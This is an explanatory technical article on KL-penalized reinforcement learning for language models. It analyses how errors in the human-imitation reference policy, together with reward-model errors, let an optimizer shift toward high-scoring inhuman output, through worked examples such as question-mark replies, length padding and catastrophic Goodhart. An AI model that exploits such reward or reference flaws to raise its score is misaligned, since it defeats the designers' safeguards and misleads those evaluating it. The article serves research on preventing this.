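# How optimizers exploit errors in the human behavior model used as a reference policy

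## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving human-like behavior

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, such as a sentence or a chess move, a reward function scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score rarely captures everything the designers want, so a system that optimizes it hard enough tends to behave in ways that score well but that nobody would have asked for. One common safeguard is to train a second model to imitate people, and to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the first system's behavior moves away from the second model's.

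The penalty works only as well as the imitation model matches human behavior. Imitation models give some outputs far more probability than people do, and an optimizer can shift to those outputs with little penalty. To see how, the reader first needs to know how an imitation model is made, and then the exact form of the penalty.

### How a model learns to imitate

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities assigned to each token in y.

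The human distribution h(y) is the probability that the people being imitated would produce y in the situation at hand. Nobody can write h down, but developers have a sample from it in the form of text that people wrote. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a model q to maximize the average of ln q(y) over this sample. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a model that had already learned to predict text in a large corpus and trained it further on Reddit posts that included the poster's own summary. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts. The resulting q gives high probability to the kind of summary a Reddit user would write.

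The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of mismatch between two distributions. KL(h||q) is the average of ln(h/q) over outputs drawn from h. It is zero when h and q agree and positive otherwise. Lambert (2026) shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that maximum likelihood minimizes this quantity, since the part that does not depend on q is constant. The average is over human text, so the training loss rises steeply when q gives low probability to something people do write. Outputs that people never write affect the loss only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one.

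In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The imitation model q is the reference policy. The trained policy π usually starts as a copy of q and is then trained on the reward, while q stays fixed. Papers use other letters, most often π_ref or ρ for q, and β for the coefficient written below as λ.

### The objective and its optimum

The trained policy maximizes

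E[r(y)] − λ·KL(π||q),

where r is the reward, both averages run over π's own outputs, and KL(π||q) is the average of ln(π/q). The order of the two distributions has flipped: training the imitator averages over human text, and penalizing the optimizer averages over what the optimizer produces. (The names for the two directions are a trap. Lambert calls KL(π||q) the reverse divergence, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the same expression the forward one.)

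The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose q produces a certain kind of output with probability p, while π produces only that kind, with the same relative probabilities as q within it. The ratio π/q is then 1/p for every output π produces, so the divergence is ln(1/p), which is about 0.7 nats for p = 1/2 and 6.9 nats for p = 1/1000. The coefficient λ converts nats into reward, so at λ = 0.1 a policy must gain 0.1 points of reward to offset each additional nat.

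This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = q(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

with Z whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Put π* into the objective and it rearranges to λ·ln Z − λ·KL(π||π*). Only the second term depends on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes where π equals π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with q as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence.

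A toy case has three possible summaries. Summary A is dull and common, and has reward 0. Summary B is better and rarer, and has reward 2. Summary C has reward 4, and q produces it once in a hundred tries.

| | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL(π‖q), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference q | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Optimum, λ = 2 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Optimum, λ = 1 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 1.66 | 0.92 |
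| Optimum, λ = 0.5 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 3.62 | 3.67 |

At λ = 1, the best mixture nets 1.66 − 0.92, or about 0.75. Always producing C would score the full 4 points but incur a penalty of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, for a net of −0.6, which is worse than leaving q unchanged. If λ is halved, C dominates the best mixture. The formula uses only C's probability under q and its score, so the result is the same whether C is a brilliant summary or gibberish that fools the scorer.

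π* gives some probability to every output that q can produce, so the penalty never eliminates the bad ones. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) argues that, near the optimum, making bad outputs less likely must reduce the penalized return. An output with q(y) = 0 also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. That rarely helps with language models because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, they usually give every token some probability, however small the product over a long text becomes.

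Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Korbak and colleagues stress that this happens even with a perfect reward, because plain reward maximization includes no term that favors variety.

Real training only approximates π*. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) estimated the optimum for a small model by drawing many samples from q and reweighting them. Their trained policy was still well short of this optimum after two million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula also implies that two answers with equal reward should keep the ratio of probabilities they had under q, but *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that in practice models lose variety among correct answers.

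### Penalties, budgets and tokens

A designer can maximize reward subject to a limit on the divergence, KL(π||q) ≤ B, instead of penalizing each nat. The solution has the same exponential form, with λ set so that the divergence equals B. In the toy case, a limit of 0.92 nats reproduces the λ = 1 row.

Scaling the rewards changes the optimum under a fixed coefficient but not under a budget. In the toy case at λ = 1, doubling every reward moves the optimum to the bottom row and raises its divergence from 0.92 nats to 3.67. A budget also makes training runs easier to compare. Ziegler and colleagues used one for part of their work because runs with the same coefficient and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For two summarization tasks, they fixed λ at 0.1 and 0.03. For two tasks in which the model continued a passage of fiction in a given style, they set targets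 of 6 and 10 nats, and a controller adjusted λ by at most 2% per step until the measured divergence matched. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a budget that covers an agent's whole lifetime of actions.

A budget applies to a whole output, and an output consists of many tokens. Since π(y) and q(y) are both products over tokens, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum, and averaging over π's outputs gives the chain rule:

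KL(π||q) = E[ Σₜ KL(π(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) || q(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁)) ].

The divergence of the sequence is the expected sum of the per-token divergences, measured on the prefixes that π generates. The continuations in Ziegler's style tasks were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats averages about 0.4 per token. The divergence doesn't have to be spread evenly, though. A policy can reach the same total by always opening with a token that has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under q, then following q exactly for the remaining 23 tokens.

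Lambert describes a simple implementation in which the training program generates a text with π, computes the text's summed log-probability under both models, and subtracts the reference model's sum from π's. The result can be negative for a single text, though its expected value can't be. Because the sum grows with length, a penalty inside the reward also penalizes long answers more. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ARMOR* that developers of reasoning models, which write at length before answering, often avoid this by moving the penalty from the reward to the training loss.

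### What the penalty is for

Developers give two main reasons for the penalty, and they rest on different assumptions.

One reason for the penalty is fluency. In Ziegler et al.'s style tasks, labelers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the divergence term to keep the text coherent and on topic. They wrote that optimizing their sentiment score without a constraint would produce incoherent text, and they found that looser constraints led to higher reward but less natural samples. This argument depends on q being close to h, because text that stays near q is fluent only to the extent that q's probabilities match what people write.

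The other reason for the penalty is to keep the policy's outputs where the reward model is reliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs or small groups of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Its scores can be trusted on text like its training examples. Stiennon and colleagues say the KL term keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from those examples, and also deters it from collapsing onto a single output. For keeping the reward reliable, it hardly matters how accurately q models people, as long as the labeled examples came from q.

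Some arithmetic on the style tasks suggests that this budget gives limited protection. The smaller sentiment model learned from 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each, or 20,000 texts. A policy could stay within ten nats while writing only a kind of text that q produces once in 22,000 tries, so the labelers would have seen about one example of it. The trained policy showed no sign of doing this, and labelers preferred it to the untuned model in 88% of comparisons. But that result reflects the optimizer used in 2019, and the budget would have permitted much worse behavior.

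### From melodies to reasoning models

The mathematics comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller pursues a goal while staying near some default behavior. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought it to models that generate sequences. They trained a network by maximum likelihood to predict the next note of a melody and kept a frozen copy as the prior policy. They then trained a second network with a reward for following rules of music theory and a penalty for diverging from the copy, and applied the same method to text encodings of molecules. They reasoned that neither the data nor the hand-written rules could be fully trusted, so each should correct the other. One fault they wanted the reward to correct was the first network's tendency to repeat the same token too often.

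Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) then applied the method to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, training chatbots on recorded conversations with rewards such as the cheerfulness of the human's replies. They split the penalty into two terms: ln q, which favors realistic wording, and −ln π, which favors variety. In the same year, Ziegler's group applied the method to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2, and a year later Stiennon's group scaled it up. The Stiennon group's 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer beat the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-only model ten times its size. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, made the method widely known.

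In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were reinforcement learners tied by a KL penalty to a "purely predictive" base policy. That description still fits training on human preferences fairly well, since Lambert, in the September 2026 version of his book, finds the penalty in most RLHF implementations. It is no longer safe for reasoning training, where a program checks whether the answer to a math or coding problem is right, developers worry less about the reward being wrong, and runs last longer. Lambert lists Magistral, OpenReasonerZero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN among the projects that dropped the penalty to let the model explore. Huang and colleagues report that DAPO, a widely used training algorithm, also omits it.

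When reasoning training keeps the penalty, it is often very weak. Huang's group gives the coefficient for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as 0.001. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the objective above would then let one correct answer offset the penalty for a thousand nats of divergence from the reference policy. Training algorithms rescale rewards, so this figure is only a guide. The group's tests on a seven-billion-parameter math model support this pattern. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 delayed a decline in validation scores but didn't prevent it, while a coefficient of 1 prevented both the decline and the improvement.

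Even a weak penalty can be useful. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* that training small models to answer spatial questions about video easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. They suspect that the task itself may be part of the reason.

The description "purely predictive" is also less accurate now. Stiennon's reference policy imitated Reddit users. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the research institute Ai2, starts by training on about a million examples, most of them written by other AI models, and the resulting model is the usual choice of reference. Some methods also replace the reference during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures divergence from the previous round's policy instead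 of the original one. Such a q still starts from a model that learned to predict mostly human text, but it is no longer simply an estimate of h. Developers of the leading commercial models have not published full training details, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those models are still trained with the penalty, or which reference policy it uses.

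## What counts as an error in the human model, and what it costs to exploit

The KL penalty measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the reference policy q, but the designers want to know how far it has moved from people. For any output, the ratio π/h equals π/q multiplied by q/h. Taking logarithms and averaging over the outputs of π gives

KL(π||h) = KL(π||q) + E_π[ln(q/h)].

The training program computes the first term on the right and penalizes it. Nobody can compute the second term, because nobody can write down h. The second term is large when π favors overweighted outputs, which are outputs that q produces far more often than people do.

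Suppose people answer some question with nothing but a row of question marks once in a billion replies, and q does so once in ten thousand. A policy that always answers this way is ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats from q. The second term adds ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 nats, so the policy is 20.7 nats from people, and the penalty registers less than half of that. If people did it once in 10²⁰ replies, the second term would be 36.8 nats and the penalty would still reflect only 9.2. If they never did it, the second term would be infinite. It has no upper bound, however small the first term is. (It does have a lower bound of −KL(π||q), since the sum can't be negative.)

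The average is taken over π's outputs, so an error in q does no harm if it affects only outputs that π never produces. Optimizing for reward changes which outputs π produces, so those errors can start to matter. A reference policy can therefore look fine to people who read its samples and still be unsafe to stay close to.

### Small divergences don't add up

Cohen and colleagues give a two-line proof that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Even if π is close to q and people are close to q, π need not be close to people. Ordinary distances do satisfy the inequality, so two towns that each lie within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

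In a simple example, the trusted person h can either act or refrain, and never acts. The imitator q acts with probability ε/2, where ε is any small positive number, and the trained policy π copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(π||q) is zero, and KL(h||q) is −ln(1−ε/2), which is less than ε. But KL(π||h) is infinite, because π sometimes acts and the person never does. With ε = 0.01, the imitator acts once in 200 tries, and KL(h||q) is only 0.005 nats.

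The infinity in this proof shows that the guarantee is missing, but it doesn't measure the damage. The trained policy is still an unoptimized copy of the imitator, and an act that occurs once in 200 tries may be tolerable. The damage depends on how often an optimizer can make the act happen.

The result also depends on the kind of distribution. A weaker inequality does hold between Gaussians, the bell-shaped distributions that many robot controllers use for their actions. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) starts from the known bound that if KL(A||B) is at most ε₁ and KL(B||C) is at most ε₂, then KL(A||C) is below 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), plus terms that shrink faster. Two steps of 0.01 nats therefore add up to about 0.08 nats at most. A Gaussian has a single peak, so unlike a language model, it can't put a small,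 separate lump of probability on something far from its usual behavior.

### Why training leaves the error in place

Imitation training reduces KL(h||q), and this direction of the divergence is nearly blind to overweighting. Suppose q is right about people except for a small leak:

q = (1−ε)h + εg,

where g is a distribution over outputs that people never produce. On everything people do produce, q is too low by the same factor, 1−ε. The training loss is therefore above its minimum by −ln(1−ε), which is almost exactly ε when ε is small. The KL price of the leaked outputs, meaning the divergence a policy needs in order to produce nothing else, is ln(1/ε).

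| Probability ε of the leak | Added training loss, nats per output | KL price, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000000001 | 20.7 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the training loss falls by a factor of ten million, while the KL divergence needed to exploit the error rises by a factor of 4.5. If the human model wrongly gives some outputs a total probability of one in ten thousand, reducing that probability further would barely lower the training loss, but an optimizer can still make those outputs certain with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats.

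*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the penalty for giving probability to things absent from the data as zero, which is right apart from a small increase in loss, ε. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (2019) observes that maximum likelihood depends on how much probability a model moves away from the training data, not on where that probability goes. Moving probability to slightly awkward sentences therefore raises the loss exactly as much as moving the same amount to a single phrase that a reward model overrates.

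A model can score well on log-likelihood even if most of its samples are noise. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) considers a mixture that draws from an excellent image model 1% of the time and from pure noise otherwise. Its average log-likelihood is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats worse than the excellent model's. Even for 32-by-32-pixel images, the gaps between competing models can run to thousands of nats, so the mixture would still score very well.

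The leak can be measured in language models. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts a given text the same way. Many other token sequences spell the same text, but they never occur in training data, however much of it there is. Language models still give them some probability. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that removing these impossible sequences lowers KL(data||model) by exactly −ln Z, where Z is the total probability the model gives to the possible ones. This is the −ln(1−ε) above, and it holds whether or not the model is otherwise accurate.

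They then estimated Z for several models. For Llama 3.1 8B, on test sentences averaging about 22 words, removing the impossible sequences cut the loss from 161.5 bits per sentence to 160.1. This 1.4-bit reduction implies that Z is about 0.38, so about 62% of the model's probability is on whole sequences that could never appear in its training data. Yet this accounts for less than 1% of its loss. The chance of splitting the text wrongly at any one token is tiny, but it accumulates over a long text. This error is mostly harmless because the decoded text can look normal, but it shows that a model can have a low loss and a very large ε.

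The reason a model leaks probability onto impossible words is fairly well understood. Its loss would be infinite if a word occurred that it had given zero probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that a model must therefore either rule out exactly the impossible words in every context, which is hard, or keep a little probability on every word. They describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, which is the equation above applied at each token. More careful reasoning wouldn't remove the leak. Cohen and colleagues point out that even an ideal Bayesian imitator keeps some probability on actions that nobody has taken, because it can't rule them out.

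Minimizing the other direction, KL(q||h), would produce a model that avoids anything people rarely do. But *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) notes that such a model may ignore whole kinds of behavior that people do show. KL(q||h) is also hard to compute, because it requires the human probability of each thing the model writes, and a collection of human text doesn't provide those probabilities.

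### How much behavior a budget can move

A policy needn't produce leaked outputs every time. Suppose it does so with probability p. The cheapest way is to keep the relative probabilities within each of the two groups, leaked and human-like, as they are under q. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that the divergence splits exactly into a term for the balance between good and bad outputs and further terms for changes within each group. Those further terms can only add to the cost. A policy with budget B can therefore reach any p that satisfies

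p·ln(p/ε) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−ε)) ≤ B.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and B = 5, the largest such p is about 0.615. Five nats turn something that q does once in ten thousand tries into most of what π does. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Probability ε of the leak | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 16% | 61.5% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 41% | 76% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.9% | 27% | 52% |

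As a rule of thumb, the share is somewhat more than the budget divided by the KL price.

The problem in the bottom row also affects accurate reference policies. If people do something once in a billion tries and q has that right, a budget of five nats still lets the policy do it 27% of the time. If q instead puts the probability at one in ten thousand, the share rises to 61.5%. A logarithmic penalty is a weak defense against rare behavior in general, and this kind of error in q makes it weaker. A perfect reference would rule out the behavior completely only when h = 0, because then no finite budget allows any of it.

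The divergences in the tables are for policies restricted to a whole group of outputs, and restricting a policy to one particular output requires more. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, gives the general formula: a policy confined to one part of a mixture has a divergence of ln(1/weight) plus its divergence from that part. If a leak with ε = 10⁻⁴ consists of a million equally likely strings and the reward favors just one, a policy that always produces that string has a divergence of 9.2 + 13.8 = 23 nats.

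This can keep an optimizer from exploiting even very high-scoring nonsense. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a search for token strings that a reward model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the language model Llama 2-chat. But its log-probability under Llama 2-chat was about −1,340, or ten nats for each of its 133 tokens, which is close to what picking tokens at random would give. Producing it just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. People would almost certainly never write that string, and the ratio q/h may well be enormous, but the string is still useless as an exploit because its absolute probability under q is so low. An output becomes a problem only if it is likely enough under q as well as unlikely to come from a human.

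Whether the penalty recurs matters as much as its size. If a policy makes a one-in-ten-thousand choice in each of ten replies, and earlier choices don't make later ones more likely under q, the total penalty is about 92 nats. If the first choice makes the rest likely under q, the total may be little more than 9.2 nats. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate how a model can get stuck, using a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four. When they mixed in a uniform distribution, one out-of-place word was enough to turn the rest of the text into nonsense, because the model had never seen the new four-word history and estimated poorly what should follow.

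### When the reward outweighs the penalty

Under a penalty with coefficient λ, there is no fixed amount to spend, and the size of the reward matters. Suppose every leaked output has the same reward, every human-like output has the same lower reward, and the difference is Δ. The penalized optimum weights each output's probability under q by exp(r/λ), so the odds of a leaked output become

p/(1−p) = ε/(1−ε) · exp(Δ/λ).

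Leaked outputs become the majority when

Δ > λ·ln((1−ε)/ε).

For ε = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.92 points of reward. The value of p rises from 10% to 90% as Δ increases by 4.4λ, which is 0.44 points here.

If rewards run from 0 to 1, that is decent protection, since leaked outputs would dominate only if human-like ones scored below 0.08. At DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, the threshold drops to 0.009. A much better reference policy hardly helps at that setting, because the threshold is proportional to λ but grows only logarithmically as q improves. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ raises it only to 0.021. These figures are rough because rewards are rescaled during training.

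A hard budget on divergence sets no minimum gain for exploiting an error. In the two-reward case, an optimizer allowed five nats of divergence will use them for any positive gain, even a thousandth of a point. A budget therefore limits how far the optimizer can move from the reference policy, while a penalty can keep small reward errors from being worth exploiting. A controller that adjusts λ to hit a target divergence behaves like a budget.

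Constant rewards are a strong assumption, because in practice some human-like outputs score much better than others, and the leaked outputs have to compete with the best of them. The exact condition replaces each group's reward with λ·ln E[exp(r/λ)], where the expectation is taken over that group under q. This gives extra weight to the group's high-scoring outputs. Suppose one in a hundred human-like answers earns the same top score as the leaked outputs, and ε is 10⁻⁴. The penalized optimum then produces those good answers about a hundred times as often as the leaked outputs. Overweighted outputs are a danger mainly where the reward rates them above what people write, or where top-scoring human answers are even rarer under q than the overweighted outputs are.

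### Too much probability and too little

The model q can also err in the opposite direction, by giving an output less probability than people do. Then ln(q/h) is negative and the penalty overstates how inhuman the output is. If people do something one time in ten, the penalty for making it certain should be 2.3 nats, but it rises to 9.2 if q puts the probability at one in ten thousand. Underweighting therefore blocks good behavior, rather than letting bad behavior through as overweighting does.

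Training discourages underweighting because the loss is measured on human text. A policy that copied people perfectly would have a divergence of KL(h||q) from the reference, which is what training minimizes. But this is an average, so q can still be badly wrong about things that are rare in the data.

The two errors are linked because q's probabilities must sum to one, so if q gives some outputs too little probability, it must give others too much. If q never gave any output more probability than people do, the second term in the decomposition couldn't be positive, and limiting KL(π||q) would also limit KL(π||h). A q whose probabilities sum to one can meet that condition only by equaling h, so Cohen and colleagues use a version that leaves some probability unassigned.

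Measuring both errors requires a language whose true probabilities are known. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made one by training a model on 1.5 million web sentences and treating its output as the language. They trained new models on a million sentences from this language and compared the new models' log-probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 other sentences from it. The new models gave sentences from the language too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement leveled off before the shortfall disappeared.

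To find the missing probability, the researchers scrambled test sentences with up to 30 random edits each, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. They scored 15 million such strings. The trained model consistently overestimated the probability of heavily scrambled strings, including some that were exactly as rare in the artificial language as real sentences whose probability it underestimated.

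This is about as direct as evidence of overweighting gets, but it has limits. The models tested were small GPT-2-generation models and an older recurrent network, and the "true" language was generated by a neural network, so it may be less structured than English. The experiments measured the error as the log ratio ln(q/h) for individual strings. That doesn't give the total probability of ill-formed text, ε, which determines the penalty for exploiting the error.

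In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) show that underweighting can hinder learning. They trained a small model to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. Most of the steps carried over, but at a few points the model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter, and a mistake there nearly always made the answer wrong. The penalty pulled the policy back toward this tendency in the reference, and the probability of the right token often fell back to its starting level. The policy learned the task far better when the researchers weakened the penalty wherever the reference was uncertain.

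That fix can't help where the reference is confidently wrong, as they acknowledge. It could also backfire, because the reference may be uncertain in the same places where it mistakenly gives probability to junk, and a weaker penalty there would discourage the junk less. Robot controllers can also have confidently wrong references. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that imitation models became falsely certain away from their training data, so the penalty on good actions became extremely large.

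### Would no person do this?

These failures are often described as outputs no person would produce. Taken literally, that means h = 0, which is hard to establish and often false.

An output's absence from the training data doesn't establish an error in the human model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews Good and Turing's estimate of the chance that the next example will be missing from the sample, which is the fraction of the sample made up of examples that occur exactly once. Nearly every summary that a Reddit user writes is unique, so by that estimate nearly every future one will be new as well. LeBrun and colleagues illustrate the point with a sentence about a park pond full of Diet Coke, which had probably never been written before but which anyone would accept as English.

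It is easier to test how often people produce a kind of output than how often they produce one specific output. For example, if none of n independent human examples is empty, people's rate of empty replies is probably below 3/n. With 100,000 examples, that rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, so a policy that always gives an empty reply diverges from human behavior by at least 10.4 nats. A sample of that size can't support a much higher lower bound, and no sample can show that the divergence is infinite.

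Some behavior that looks inhuman is just rare. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* examined answers to six open-ended survey questions, such as how the respondent was feeling that day. Between 0% and 1% of respondents, depending on the sample, typed gibberish more than once, and one example Pew prints is clearly someone mashing a keyboard. If h for a survey answer includes gibberish at a rate of 1%, a perfect model q would let a policy answer only in gibberish with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. q has no error in that case. The problem is that the designers chose to imitate a population that includes people they don't want to imitate, and a more accurate q won't fix that.

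Other outputs would be normal for a human in a different context. Around 2% to 4% of people who had signed themselves up for online polls repeatedly gave answers that didn't follow from the question, and many of those answers would be unremarkable elsewhere. Since h is the distribution for the specific situation, the human model can badly overweight an ordinary sentence or silence. People often leave messages unanswered, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teaching conversations would have the teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just apologized for being a bother. These judgments are about how often something happens in a context, so someone who knows the context has to make them.

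The hardest case is junk in the training data. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that in C4, a large collection of web text, ten question marks in a row occur about 9 million times and ten hyphens in a row 4.4 million times. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) finds that the most common phrases in its web text include "read more" and "click button". A model that reproduces such strings as often as they occur in the data has made no statistical error, but whether it is wrong about people depends on what h stands for.

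Writing d for the distribution of the training data makes the ambiguity explicit:

ln(q/h) = ln(q/d) + ln(d/h).

The first part is the difference between the model and its data, which more data or a larger model can reduce. The second part is the difference between the data and people. Better training does not reduce this part, and a model that fits d more closely will reproduce the junk more faithfully. If h means the people the designers want the system to resemble, both parts count as errors in the reference policy, and the optimizer can exploit either one for the same penalty. The second part can be large when, as with Tülu 3, the examples to imitate come mostly from other AI models. Any habit those models have and people lack is then in d from the start, and a low training loss on the examples suggests that q has learned it.

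## Telling a wrong human model apart from a wrong reward

A trained policy can start producing high-scoring nonsense because the reward is wrong, because the reference policy gave the nonsense far too much probability, or both. People usually blame the reward, often correctly, but the two faults need different repairs. Better preference data won't correct the reference policy, and a reward model that overrates long answers will still overrate them after the reference policy is improved.

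### Four combinations

Take the reply that consists of a row of question marks, which people send once in a billion replies and q sends once in ten thousand. Set λ at 0.1 and suppose that all ordinary replies earn the same reward. A correct reward puts the question marks 0.5 points below ordinary replies, and a faulty one puts them 1.2 points above. The formula for the penalized optimum then gives the share of replies that are question marks:

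| | Reference right (1 in a billion) | Reference wrong (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward right (0.5 below) | 7 in a trillion | 7 in ten million |
| Reward wrong (1.2 above) | 0.016% | 94% |

The faulty reward multiplies the odds of question marks by about 160,000, and the faulty reference multiplies them by 100,000. The odds start at one in a billion, so neither factor alone makes the behavior common, but together they make it the norm.

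If the human model and the reward are both right, a summarizer learns to write clear, accurate summaries more often than Reddit users do, which is what the designers wanted.

If the reward is right and only the reference q is wrong, q might, for example, loop endlessly on one in fifty math problems, which people never do. A program that checks answers gives those attempts no reward, so training makes them rarer. Some outputs that people wouldn't produce can even be welcome here, such as a correct proof in a style no mathematician would use.

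If only the reward is wrong, the policy exaggerates something people really do. Raters tend to like detail, so reward models often overrate length, and even a perfect human model would assign long answers substantial probability. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that a policy trained without a KL penalty came close to the maximum answer length, while a penalty kept answers shorter.

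The question marks appear only when both the human model and the reward are wrong, and the same is true of most inhuman output from a penalized optimizer. One error is sometimes enough. If the reward model overrates the question marks by 2.5 points instead of 1.2, they make up 98.6% of replies even with a perfect reference. And if an act is dangerous enough, a rate of 7 in ten million may be too high even when the reward is right.

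### Swapping in the true human distribution

Most cases can be settled by asking whether the behavior's reward would still outweigh the penalty, or the behavior would still fit within the budget, if q were replaced with the true human distribution h and nothing else changed. If so, the fault lies in the reward or in KL divergence itself; otherwise, it lies in the reference.

When the reward is off by 1.2 points, replacing the reference with an accurate human model cuts the share of replies with question marks from 94% to 0.016%, so the original reference caused the problem. The swap has little effect when the reward is off by 2.5 points, which indicates that the reward is the cause. Padding also persists after the swap, because people do write long answers.

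If even a trivial reward error is enough to cause the failure, the problem is the KL constraint itself. A hard KL budget doesn't require a minimum reward gain for diverging from the reference, so even with a perfect reference, a policy could use the budget to produce rare nonsense that scores a thousandth of a point higher. No realistic reward is accurate enough to rule out errors that small, so it makes more sense to attribute the failure to the budget than to the reward.

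The failure can be partly due to the reference and partly due to the budget. With a budget of ten nats, the swap reduces the question marks from 100% of replies to 52%, so both contribute. The test also covers only one behavior at a time. If the budget no longer allowed question marks, the optimizer might switch to something else that the reward overrates and that people do write. Finding that the reference is wrong therefore doesn't show that the reward is right, since the reward still gave nonsense a high score.

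Nobody can run this experiment on English, though it would be possible in an artificial language like the one LeBrun's group built. For real text, developers have to rely on theory and indirect measurements.

### Reward errors that a perfect reference can't contain

The theory gives a clear answer in one case. Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0 as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example.

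Their theorem applies when the reward is heavy-tailed, with a finite mean, over the reference policy's outputs. For any target M and any δ > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below δ. The theorem assumes that each action fully determines the next state and that the reward depends only on the finished output, as when a model writes a text and a reward model scores it. X and V need not be independent.

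One can construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and the optimized policy produces such outputs with probability 10/t. At t = 1,000, it produces them 1% of the time, which raises the average reward by about 15 points at a divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a chance e^(−t) of exceeding t, a gain of ten points would require about ten nats however high the threshold.

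Kwa's group also proves that if V is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the reference has almost the same average V. The measured reward can therefore be very large while the outputs are worth about the same on average as the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

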